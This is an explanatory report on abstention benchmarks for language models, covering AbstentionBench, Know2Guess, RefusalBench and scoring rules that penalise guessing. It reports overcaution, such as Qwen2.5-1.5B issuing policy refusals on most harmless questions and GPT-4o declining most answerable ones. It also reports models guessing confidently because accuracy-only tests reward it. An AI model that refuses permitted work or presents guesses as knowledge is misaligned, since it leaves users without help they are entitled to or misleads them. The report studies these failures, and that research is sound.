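For example, a problem might be to find how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre. The deletion leaves only the question "How many bolts in total does it take?" Given that question, s1.1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, settled on the Golden Gate Bridge as the subject and answered 1,000,000.

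The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025. They include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, but eight of the 20 are versions of Llama 3.1, either from different stages of training or trained by another developer. The main measure is recall, which is the same as Know2Guess's rate of productive abstention. A second language model judged whether each response was an abstention.

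| Model | Recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 75% |
| o1 | 66% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1, built from Qwen2.5 32B | 43% | 80% |

These averages combine question types with very different results. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 95 percent of the outdated facts and 79 percent of the questions with unknown answers, but on only 53 percent of those with false premises. Across individual datasets, recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

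Model size made almost no difference to recall. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the 8B version, yet its recall was only two points higher. Its accuracy on the answerable questions was also only four points higher, so the small gap in recall may partly reflect the choice of questions. Many of them come with a passage to read and don't require much stored knowledge.

The finding that drew the most attention is that reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24 percent. That figure is in percentage points and averages two pairs of models. Abstention recall fell by 20 points from Llama 3.3 70B to DeepSeek R1 Distill and by 28 points from Qwen2.5 32B to s1.1, which are relative drops of 30 and 39 percent.

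Kirichenko and colleagues found related evidence when they varied how long s1.1 could reason. With more reasoning, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. Its reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but it then gave a definite answer.

Still, two models are little evidence for a claim about reasoning training in general. Both are open models that other developers fine-tuned for reasoning. In the Tülu 3 series, the researchers could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers on mathematics and other checkable tasks. That stage lowered average recall by only two points in the 8B model and one point in the 70B model. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, came within three points of GPT-4o. The test procedure may have contributed too, because the researchers ended s1.1's reasoning by adding the words "Final Answer:",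 which encourage the model to answer.

### Later runs

There is little evidence on how newer models perform on AbstentionBench. Wizwand, a site that collates benchmark results, lists recall for three models from late 2025 on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information (*Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*). GPT-5.2 has a recall of 68 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 both have 62 percent. These percentages fit a sample of about 53 unanswerable problems, so the six-point gap could easily be chance. Wizwand also reports that the same models score 83 to 100 percent on unknown answers and 56 to 67 percent on false premises. If these second-hand figures are accurate, false premises and incomplete mathematics problems remained difficult for frontier models a year later.

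The listed results for outdated facts are harder to interpret. Wizwand reports a recall of 73 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36 percent for GPT-5.2 and 20 percent for Gemini 3. If the run used the original labels from 2024, the models with low scores may have given the newer answers. Correct answers from Gemini 3 would then count as failures under labels that were right for GPT-4o.

### An audit of the labels

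Kirichenko and colleagues took most of their labels from the original datasets or generated them by rule. They rejected some material after inspecting it, including a set of web searches that were often answerable without the accompanying text. But Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found no report of a separate check on the final questions and labels, so they audited the benchmark in an appendix to *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*.

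They started with four models they had trained, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters. They flagged a question if all four models made the same decision, to answer or to abstain, and the label called for the opposite. Their counts add up to 3,821 flagged questions out of 35,641, or 10.7 percent. The rate ranged from zero in one set of questions with unknown answers to almost a third in two other sets.

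Li and colleagues then examined six of the datasets with high rates, reading the original papers and the code that had produced the labels:

| Dataset | Flagged | Problem with the labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice | 32.6% | The prompt demands an answer | Whether to help a friend unload stolen art; the reply must be exactly A or B |
| MediQ | 32.5% | The question stays answerable after the deletion | Which operation removes the entire breast? (Mastectomy is an option) |
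| Known Unknown Questions | 17.2% | Some open-ended questions count as unanswerable, and some vague ones as answerable | How will new deep-sea technology affect marine archaeology? |
| MMLU history | 16.7% | The answer options give the answer away | What is the monk Xuanzang known for? (One option describes his retrieval of Buddhist texts from India) |
| ALCUNA | 15.2% | The prompt invites the model to use its own knowledge of biology | A property that the supplied description of a species leaves out |
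| SQuAD 2.0 | 11.1% | The passage still contains the answer after the question has changed | How many network technologies existed before 1973? (The passage mentions "about twenty") |

MoralChoice is the clearest case. Its prompt limits the model to A or B and forbids it to begin with phrases such as "I cannot". But the label requires the model to abstain, which it can do only by disobeying the prompt.

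Kirichenko and colleagues describe removing all the patient's details from MediQ questions, but Li and colleagues found that the first sentence was still there. Even complete deletion makes a question unanswerable only if the answer depended on the deleted context. The mastectomy question asks for the meaning of a medical term, so it would still be answerable without any of the patient's details.

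The audit doesn't show that 10.7 percent of the labels are wrong. Four models may agree because the label is mistaken, or because they all make the same mistake, such as accepting a false premise. AbstentionBench is meant to detect the second kind of failure, which is more likely here because all four models went through the same special training. For example, the audit flagged 18.4 percent of (QA)², a dataset of false premises, but Li and colleagues didn't identify any problem with its labels. The main evidence against the six datasets is therefore the examples and the way the labels were made. A stronger audit would have people relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels.

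### What remains of the headline findings

Label errors of this kind make models look worse at abstaining than they are. Li and colleagues measured the effect by removing two of the faulty datasets, MoralChoice and MediQ, and rescoring five versions of a 14-billion-parameter model. With an ordinary prompt, the versions abstained on 51–59 percent of the remaining unanswerable questions, up from 45–52 percent before the removal. Even the best version still failed to abstain on about four in ten. The other four faulty datasets were still included, so the true failure rate may be somewhat lower.

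The effect on the original averages is probably similar. If Kirichenko and colleagues gave all 20 datasets equal weight, removing two with a recall of zero would raise an average from 66 to 73 percent. The models would still often miss false premises and invent quantities, so it seems safe to conclude that they often answer when they shouldn't.

The finding about model size is less secure. Questions that every model gets "wrong" because of a bad label make the models' scores more alike, which can hide a real improvement. The errors may also count more heavily against capable models, which should be better at working out the answer from any clues the deletion left behind. Li and colleagues found only small differences between their own models of 4 and 14 billion parameters on the full benchmark. But they published cleaned results for just one size, so they didn't show whether the differences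 grow once the bad labels are removed.

Label errors cast less doubt on the fall in recall after reasoning training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each reasoning model with the model it came from on the same questions, so a label error affects the result only if the two models respond to that question differently. They also found lower recall on two datasets in which Li and colleagues flagged few questions, GSM8K with the context deleted (0.9 percent) and the UMWP mathematics problems (5.5 percent). Bad labels may have exaggerated the overall fall but are unlikely to explain it.

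Other kinds of reasoning training may not have the same effect. Li and colleagues trained a raw 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, first with worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. When the prompt asked the model to abstain where appropriate, its recall fell from 60 to 50 percent. With an ordinary prompt, its recall rose from 39 to 45 percent. This isn't a direct replication, because the starting model had not yet learned to follow instructions, but it shows that the direction of the effect can depend on the prompt. The reward probably matters too, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that abstention improved when training rewarded efficiency.

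### Spotting unanswerable questions by their wording

Even when the labels are correct, a model can abstain on the right questions without identifying why they have no answer if the unanswerable questions in a test differ in style from the answerable ones.

Researchers check for this with a simple classifier that is given only the text of the questions. It learns from labelled examples which words or letter sequences are more common in each group and scores new questions. It has no stored facts about observatories or countries, so any success must come from the wording.

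| Dataset | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | AUROC from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know2Guess | Five public datasets, some questions altered | Templates filled in by a program | 0.98 |
| SelfAware | Different sources and topics from the unanswerable ones | Often philosophical | 0.87 |
| CREPE | Real questions from a Reddit forum | Real questions from the same forum | 0.59 |

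Wagner tested SelfAware and CREPE with the same kind of classifier, so their scores of 0.87 and 0.59 can be compared fairly. For Know2Guess, Meng and colleagues used a more detailed classifier that also counted letter sequences and pairs of words. Their score might have been a little lower with Wagner's method.

CREPE's questions are difficult to sort by wording because people asked them on Explain Like I'm Five, a forum for simple explanations, and those who asked the roughly one quarter with a false premise apparently believed it. A question in this style would be "Why do we use only ten percent of our brains?" It has the same form as "Why do we need eight hours of sleep?" and contains no unusual name that would reveal the false premise.

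The classifier in Know2Guess was trained on only 120 development questions, 27 of them unanswerable. The words that counted most towards "unanswerable" included "observatory", "composer", "festival" and "was", while "what", "is", "and" and "in" were among those that counted towards "answerable". A question about when an observatory opened therefore scores as likely unanswerable whether or not the observatory exists.

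At its standard cut-off, the classifier caught only 46 percent of the zone D test questions, though it raised no false alarms. The AUROC is still 0.98 because most zone D questions, even those below the cut-off, scored higher than most answerable ones. The classifier caught 62 percent of the questions with missing information, 51 percent of those with unsupported combinations and 31 percent of those with invented entities.

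Some of these cues harm the test more than others. When a question leaves out necessary information, a reader is meant to see that from the wording, but the word "observatory" has nothing to do with whether the Quellmarsh Observatory exists.

### What an abstaining model might be doing

Suppose a model abstains when asked what year the Quellmarsh Observatory opened. It may have detected that it has no information about that name, which is what the test is supposed to measure. It may instead abstain on any rare or oddly formed name. Or its training may have included many questions about made-up institutions with "I don't know" as the right response, so that it now abstains on questions of this general form.

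All three produce the same score on the Quellmarsh question, but their scores differ on a question about the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, which opened in the seventeenth century. A model that relies on the form of the question might abstain there too, but the mistake would go unnoticed if the test had hardly any real observatories. A little-known real observatory would be an even better check, because it would also catch models that treat every unfamiliar name as invented.

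Wagner tried part of this remedy in a separate set of questions, asking the same kinds of factual question about invented countries and well-known real ones. The shared templates remove many differences in wording, but the two groups still differ in fame, so a model can do well by abstaining on any country that doesn't appear often in its training data.

A high AUROC also doesn't prove that models use the cues. The classifier was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, which the tested models did not receive. Llama-3-8B's few abstentions also don't match the classifier's results very well. They include some invented entities but no unsupported combinations, which the classifier detected more easily. The wording test shows that a shortcut exists, but testing whether a particular model uses the shortcut requires questions on which it fails.

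Meng and colleagues checked zone D by hand. Several reviewers assessed every question for clarity, plausibility and whether it had a unique answer. The researchers also searched the web for the distinctive names and relations, and found nothing that would establish an answer to any of the questions. They confirmed that words such as "fictional" and "imaginary" didn't appear. This is good evidence that the labels are right, though a search can't rule out an unindexed or private source.

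The checks can't remove the wording problem, because it appears only when someone compares all the unanswerable questions with all the answerable ones. A reviewer can read the Quellmarsh question, find it clear and plausible, search for the observatory and correctly conclude that it doesn't exist, without seeing that observatories are concentrated among the unanswerable questions. Meng and colleagues therefore treat the AUROC of 0.98 as a warning about what their test measures, despite the review.

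Models find unanswerable questions much harder to recognize when the wording gives few clues. When Wagner instructed a model to check the premises of the CREPE questions, it challenged sound and false premises alike, with 57 percent false challenges. Current models also struggled to distinguish the answerable and unanswerable versions of questions in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, where the two versions differ by only one answer option. Neither result is directly comparable with a zone D score, because the questions also differ in subject and difficulty. But a model that abstains on nine out of ten questions about invented observatories may do far worse on false premises that real people believed.

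## How is "I don't know" told apart from a refusal?

Suppose one user asks a model how to find the phone number of Theo Quellmarsh, an invented person, and another asks how to find the number of a real person who keeps it private. The model could reply to both, "I'm sorry, I can't help you find that number." The first reply would be an abstention, because there is no number to find, and the second would be a policy refusal, because it applies a rule about privacy.

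The user's next step also differs. More information or a search tool may produce an answer after an abstention, but neither should help after a policy refusal. In that case, the user should check whether the rule covers the request.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of questions. Each set has a question about something unsupported, a similar question about something sensitive, and a harmless, answerable version of each. They use "refusal" for declining to answer either the unsupported or the sensitive question. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, also use the word broadly. They sort refusals into 16 categories, some for what a model cannot do and others for what it should not do, and one reply can belong to several. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026)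 instead uses "abstention" to cover ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety. Two published "refusal rates" may therefore measure different things.

### Replies that are only partly an abstention

Many replies neither answer nor decline outright. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, produced many of them by removing the main subject from 142 factual questions. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Researchers count the possible replies differently:

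- *A request for clarification* ("Which chief do you mean?"). Kirichenko and colleagues and Sadi and colleagues count it as abstention. Know2Guess's strict parser treats it as a wrong answer unless the model also outputs the abstention tag.
- *A hedged guess* ("Most likely the Apache"). In AbstentionBench, it counts as abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, it counts as an answer.
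- *An answer based on an assumption* ("If you mean Geronimo, the Apache"). *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses nearly the same instructions as AbstentionBench but adds "making assumptions" to the signs of abstention. The robot benchmark counts an answer to one reasonable interpretation as an answer, even with a disclaimer.
- *Partial answers for several readings* ("The Apache for Geronimo, the Lakota for Sitting Bull"). AbstentionBench counts this as abstention, while Sadi and colleagues grade the answers it contains.
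- *A challenge to the premise* ("Leopards don't have wings"). AbstentionBench counts it as abstention, even if the model goes on to answer a corrected question.

Whether hedged answers count as abstentions can change results considerably. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, about 200 of the models' 1,169 attempted answers contained a hedge. Counting all of these as abstentions would remove about 128 wrong answers from the results, but also about 72 right ones. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test about concepts that do not exist, avoids some of this problem by reporting five types of abstention separately.

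### Three ways to classify one reply

One of the unanswerable questions in Know2Guess describes a case note with two possible diagnoses and no final assessment, and asks for the final diagnosis. Suppose a model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't give a diagnosis here." It may mean that the note doesn't contain one, or that a rule forbids medical advice. The three common methods could classify this reply in three different ways:

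| Method | What it finds | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Required output tag, strict parser | No tag, so the text counts as an attempt | Wrong answer |
| Fixed phrase list | "I'm sorry, but I can't", if the list has it as a refusal phrase | Policy refusal |
| Judge model with AbstentionBench's instructions | No diagnosis given, and the question lacks information | Probably abstention |

Credit would depend only on the judge's classification. A tag would have let the parser tell "I don't know" from a refusal, but this would have relied on the model to choose the right tag.

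Phrase lists take little computation and give the same result every time, but they can miss the reason for a reply. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of unwarranted refusals, used such a list on a sample of 256 examples from a safety-training dataset. Most of the replies containing a refusal began with it and then gave a reason. A program that matches only the opening phrase therefore ignores the reason, which is the part most likely to show whether the model was following a rule or lacked knowledge. The order in which a program checks its lists can also change the label. Know2Guess's lenient parser checks for refusal phrases first, so a reply containing both "I can't help with that" and "I don't know" could count as a refusal.

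A judge model can take the whole reply into account, but it makes mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand and used half of them for the final check of their judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The judge agreed with the human labels on 88 percent of that half. Its precision (the share of flagged replies that really were abstentions) was 86 percent, and its recall (the share of real abstentions that it flagged) was 83 percent.

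Some of these errors cancel out in the total count. For every 100 real abstentions, the judge would flag 83 and wrongly flag about 14 other replies, for a total of about 97. As a judge, GPT-4o had 96 percent precision and 77 percent recall, so it would flag only about 80 replies. Its accuracy on single replies was almost the same, at 89 percent, but its total would be further from the human count.

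The 88 percent figure may not apply to the whole benchmark. The hand-labelled replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and covered only the general datasets, not the added mathematics and science ones. The check didn't include the reasoning models whose low abstention drew so much attention. The judge also received the label for whether the model should abstain, along with a warning that the label might be wrong. The label could push the judge towards the expected result on borderline replies.

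The judge also doesn't separate abstention from policy refusal. Its instructions for false-premise questions give "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" as an example of appropriate abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a set of safety questions, which should make real policy refusals rare. But a model that wrongly applied a safety rule to an unanswerable question would still get credit for abstaining.

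### Raters who agreed on the wrong rule

Human raters can make systematic mistakes too. Sadi and colleagues gave five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 questions, each both in full and with the subject removed. Under the written rules, a reply that only asked for clarification counted as an abstention. Two raters divided the replies between them and both scored a shared sample. They agreed on whether answers in that sample were correct 92.5 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.853, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect.

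But both raters had marked all 19 requests for clarification in the shared sample as wrong answers. The high kappa showed that they were applying the same rule, even though that rule was wrong.

Sadi and colleagues then reviewed all 468 factual replies that contained clarification or refusal language, with help from an AI assistant. They recoded 247 as abstentions and left the label unchanged if a reply also offered a candidate answer. The final data contain 251 abstentions, and the other four are empty replies from a model that ran out of space. The original labels had therefore missed every abstention that contained any text.

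The correction greatly reduced the main result, the apparent harm from leaving out the subject. After it, the models abstained on 34 percent of the questions with a missing subject and got 52 percent of their attempted answers wrong, compared with 39 percent of attempted answers on the full questions. If the raters had marked all the recoded replies as wrong, the error rates would have been about 68 and 40 percent. They had marked a few as correct, but the mistake still roughly doubled the apparent harm.

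Hedges were also hard to label. The raters' kappa for expressions of uncertainty was at first only 0.498. After rereading the definitions and rescoring the replies, they reached 1.0, which shows that they agreed but not that the labels are right. By these labels, 75 percent of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, so confident wording gives readers little help in spotting a guess.

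### Qwen2.5-1.5B and the policy tag

With an explicit tag, nobody has to interpret the model's wording, but the model can output the wrong tag. In Know2Guess, Qwen2.5-1.5B output REFUSE_POLICY on 725 of the 1,080 questions (67 percent), although the prompt reserved this tag for a "genuine policy or safety restriction". Most of the questions were harmless, on subjects such as trivia and school science.

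Counting these refusals as abstentions would make the model look very different:

| Measure | Refusals kept separate | Refusals counted as abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Productive abstention | 46% | 100% |
| Unnecessary abstention | 12% | 83% |
| Reliability | 0.157 | 0.263 |
| Rank among nine models | 8th | 6th |

The perfect score on unanswerable questions would be misleading, because the model was declining almost everything.

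Qwen2.5-1.5B probably wasn't following a real policy when it used the refusal tag. It used the tag on 70 percent of the answerable questions and 54 percent of the unanswerable ones, and a safety rule has no obvious reason to cover either group. When Meng and colleagues offered no tags and asked only for an answer, the model got 253 of the answerable questions right, up from 71. When the prompt had many separators, the model output the "don't know" tag on 94 percent of the unanswerable questions and 69 percent of the answerable ones, but a change in layout shouldn't turn a safety rule into missing knowledge.

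The model seems more likely to have misread the instructions or favoured a particular tag. REFUSE_POLICY comes last in the list of options, so testers could reorder or rename the tags to see whether the model chooses it for its meaning or its position.

A model's stated reason for abstaining would be weaker evidence. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions that models had answered "Unknown" and removed that option. The models then got about 66 percent right, where chance was 50 percent. But in at least 94.6 percent of cases, the reason they gave for abstaining was that the question was objectively unanswerable. The paper concludes that the models could have answered. By the correction for guessing, however, 66 percent corresponds to knowing only about a third of the answers, so many of the abstentions may have been reasonable.

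### Refusals of harmless questions

Qwen2.5-1.5B was not typical. Of the other eight models in Know2Guess, Llama-3-8B gave one policy refusal and the rest gave none. The newer open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested in May 2026 also rarely declined ordinary questions. Of 710 replies to the full versions, nine were requests for clarification or refusals and three were empty. Most of these 12 came from multiple-choice questions whose options were missing, so unwarranted policy refusals were at most about 1 percent of replies.

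This is only a limited test, because ordinary trivia contains little that might trigger a safety rule. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, are more likely to trigger one. Sadi and colleagues asked 50 such questions but recorded only whether each reply included a safety warning. Warnings appeared in 91 percent of the replies to users who gave no information about themselves. This figure is not a refusal rate, because a warning can accompany a full answer.

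### RefusalBench: changing the passage so that declining is right

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise why a question has no answer. The models receive one or more passages and must either answer from them or output a code for what is wrong. These "refusals" are abstentions in the sense used here, and none of the codes concerns a safety policy.

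The researchers began with questions that strong models could answer and had four language models alter the question, the passage or both:

1. The original question asks when the East India Company took control of India, and the passage gives the date 1611.
2. The altered question refers only to "the company", and the passage now mentions the Dutch East India Company as well.
3. The reader can no longer tell which company the question means, so the correct output is the code for ambiguity.

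There are 176 such instructions, covering six kinds of defect at three strengths. At the lowest strength, the question remains answerable, which catches models that decline over minor defects. All four models had to approve each altered question, but on the single-passage version GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova-Pro each approved at least 99 percent of the candidates, so they added little to the check. A human expert accepted 93 percent of a sample from the single-passage version and 88 percent from the version with several documents.

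The models found some defects much easier to name than others. These are averages across the models on the single-passage version:

| Defect | Correct code | Answered anyway | Coded as missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 88% | 12% | (correct code) |
| Contradiction | 83% | 12% | 2% |
| False premise | 53% | 4% | 40% |
| Question asks for an opinion or prediction | 50% | 10% | 36% |
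| Ambiguity | 31% | 50% | 13% |
| Wrong level of detail | 8% | 6% | 82% |

When the passage had the wrong level of detail for the question, the models almost always declined but rarely gave the expected reason. An example is a question about a city's average income when the passage gives only two people's salaries. "Missing information" seems a fair description of this, so the 8 percent partly reflects how the researchers divided the categories. The models failed more clearly on ambiguity, where they answered half of the questions.

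Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on the single-passage version, declining with the right code 73 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 36 percent with several documents, where the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47 percent. GPT-4o declined all but 4 percent of the unanswerable single-passage questions, but also more than 60 percent of the answerable ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current frontier systems.

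Muhamed and colleagues conclude that neither model size nor extended reasoning improves performance, but their evidence on size is mixed. Refusal accuracy stayed below 17 percent at every size of Qwen 1.5. In Llama 3.1, the 70B model scored about three times as high as the 8B model, and in the OLMo series accuracy rose with size from 5 to 19 percent. The result on reasoning comes from Claude 4 Sonnet alone, which gained less than one percentage point when allowed to reason for longer.

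### Looking for the difference inside the model

A model's internal activity may differ between missing knowledge and a safety refusal even when its replies are worded alike. Son and colleagues recorded this activity, a long list of numbers, at the end of each prompt in their 213 sets. They subtracted the numbers for each answerable version from those for the matching question that the model declined. Averaging the differences gave one direction for missing knowledge and another for safety.

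The two directions were similar in all six models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. At the layer (processing stage) where they were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also separated the knowledge questions from their answerable versions with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. A classifier trained on the knowledge questions was only 58 to 63 percent accurate when tested on safety, where chance is 50 percent.

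The two kinds of reply differed more clearly in later layers. Son and colleagues therefore propose that the decision to decline comes first and the reason for it later, which could help explain why the replies look so alike. But they kept only sets in which all six models declined both problem questions and answered both harmless versions. This selected for clear cases, so the method may work less well on a reply like the one about the diagnosis.

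## How should answers be scored so that guessing does not pay?

After sorting a model's replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, a tester has to decide how many points each is worth. Plain accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for the other two, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. For example, a model with only a 10 percent chance of naming the right city for Fermi's reactor can expect 0.1 points if it guesses and gets zero if it abstains.

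*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice on a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for an abstention or a wrong answer, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept. The paper describes two hypothetical models that are identical except that the first abstains whenever it is unsure and the second always guesses. On 100 four-option questions of which both models know 60, the first would score 60 and the second about 70. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the second model higher, although it would give about 30 wrong answers and the first would give none.

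Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech checked the scoring rules of ten widely used benchmarks. Nine of them, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a scale from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains a false claim.

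### From test scores to trained behaviour

The proof shows what a test-taker should do to get the highest score, but not that language models have learned to do it. For that, Kalai and colleagues rely on an argument about the two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in the text, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

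In the second stage, developers adjust the model's behaviour, and they could teach it to withhold answers it is unsure of. But doing so would lower its score on most of the tests that developers use to compare models. As a result, models can still guess when they are unsure. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

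The evidence for the second step is thinner than for the first. It consists mainly of the survey of ten benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues didn't train one model under two scoring rules to compare the results. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe a more direct case, in which the scoring rule acts on the model during training rather than through a leaderboard. They point out that developers often train models to reason by rewarding only right answers, and that this often makes calibration worse and increases wrong answers on other kinds of problem.

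### A penalty tied to a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose that testers choose a confidence target t, state it in the prompt and score each reply as follows:

- a right answer earns 1 point;
- "I don't know" earns 0 points;
- a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points.

If a model's answer has a chance p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

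Since 1 − t is positive, the result is above zero only when p is greater than t. Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds the target. The table shows the effect on an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right.

| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
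| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3 | Abstain |

The paper gives the penalty for a 75 percent target as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.

The old correction for guessing is a special case of this rule, with a target of 1/m on a question with m options. A blind guess then has an expected score of zero, but a student who can rule out even one option should guess. An examiner needs a higher target to discourage guesses based on partial knowledge.

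Testers can also reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. If "I don't know" earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing, then, as with penalties, answering raises the expected score only when p exceeds t. Several large exams use or have used one of these two rules, including India's entrance tests for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. They print the rule in the instructions, so students know when a guess is worthwhile.

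Kalai and colleagues also want tests of language models to state how errors are penalised. Earlier tests of hallucination often deducted points for errors without telling the model, so developers had to guess how cautious it should be. If the test states a confidence target, one model can do best at every target by changing how often it abstains. A tester can check for this by asking the same questions with several targets. As the target rises, the model should abstain more, and the answers it still gives should be right more often. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to output a percentage.

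### Objections and an alternative

Any particular target is somewhat arbitrary, because a wrong answer does little harm in a pub quiz and a lot in a hospital. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but consider that impractical for a general test. They argue that a stated target is fair to every model, even if the tester picked it at random. A fair target can still affect how the models rank, so it seems better to report results for several targets.

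Models may also ignore the confidence target. The 12 open models Moon tested hardly changed how often they abstained when the required confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can adapt in this way. A model that ignores the target will rightly lose points, but its score won't show whether it misjudged its chances or failed to follow the instruction.

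Kalai and colleagues argue that search tools don't fully solve the problem. A model that can look up a birthday needn't guess it, but searches sometimes fail, and an accuracy score still rewards a guess when they do. Search also doesn't prevent mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few tests for hallucination would be enough, because a developer whose model guessed less would gain a little on those tests and lose on the many others that reward guessing. They would rather change the scoring of established tests such as SWE-bench. This would take some work, because faulty software can be nearly right or dangerously wrong, and the scoring rule treats both as the same error.

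Dividing answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves no place for a cautious reply such as "sometime in autumn", and a biography with 30 correct statements and one false one would count as an error. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation and call the division a "false trichotomy", but still prefer it to having only right and wrong.

Damani and colleagues avoid choosing a target. Their method has the model output an answer together with a confidence, and rewards it for both. For the confidence they use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence costs 0.81, and the same answer given with 10 percent confidence costs only 0.01. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence q, the expected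 cost is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q equals p. The model therefore does best by stating its real chance of being right.

This rule still rewards guessing. If the reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score, a guess given with its true probability p of being right has an expected reward of p², which is never negative. But someone reading "Chicago, 10 percent" can see that it is a guess and apply whatever confidence target suits the situation. Damani and colleagues report that their method improved both accuracy and calibration.

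### What Know2Guess rewards

Know2Guess's reliability score gives credit for abstaining, but only on unanswerable questions. Let u be the model's estimate of the chance that a question is unanswerable, and let p be the chance that the model's answer would count as right. Answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores u, so answering gives the higher expected score whenever p is greater than u.

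On the Fermi question, a model that recognises the reactor as real has a u close to zero, so it should name a city even if its chance of being right is only 10 percent. On the question about the invented Quellmarsh Observatory, the same model might have a u of 60 percent and a p of 5 percent, so it should abstain. The score therefore discourages answers to questions that look unanswerable, but it does not penalise guesses on questions that are clearly answerable.

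If a model can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, the share of unanswerable questions determines when it should answer. In Know2Guess, that share is 19.7 percent, which is also the score for always abstaining, so such a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 19.7 percent. In the Arctic test by Wilcox and colleagues, half the questions were unanswerable, so such a model could never score higher than by always abstaining.

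Meng and colleagues recognised that an abstention may not always deserve the same credit as a right answer, and they also calculated a cost-weighted version:

Rel(λ) = (right answers + λ × productive abstentions) / (867 + λ × 213)

Here λ is the value of a productive abstention compared with a right answer, and 867 is the number of answerable questions. At each value of λ tested (0.5, 1 and 1.5), the top three models were Qwen3.5-9B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Qwen3-8B. Lower in the ranking, Llama-3-8B fell behind Qwen2.5-3B when λ rose from 0.5 to 1.

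Changing λ moves the threshold from u to λu, but u is zero on a clearly answerable question, so a wrong answer there scores the same as an abstention for any λ. A higher λ also favours constant abstention. When λ is 1.5, a program that always abstains scores 0.269 and beats four of the nine models instead of three. Qwen3-8B would overtake Qwen3.5-9B only if λ were above 7.6, and then because it abstains on 16 more unanswerable questions, since its restraint on answerable questions would still add nothing to its score.

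### Know2Guess with a penalty for errors

Deducting one point for every wrong answer, which is equivalent to a target of 50 percent, changes the ranking. Meng and colleagues didn't publish this score, but it can be calculated from their counts. In the table below, every answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, and abstentions, refusals and parse errors score zero.

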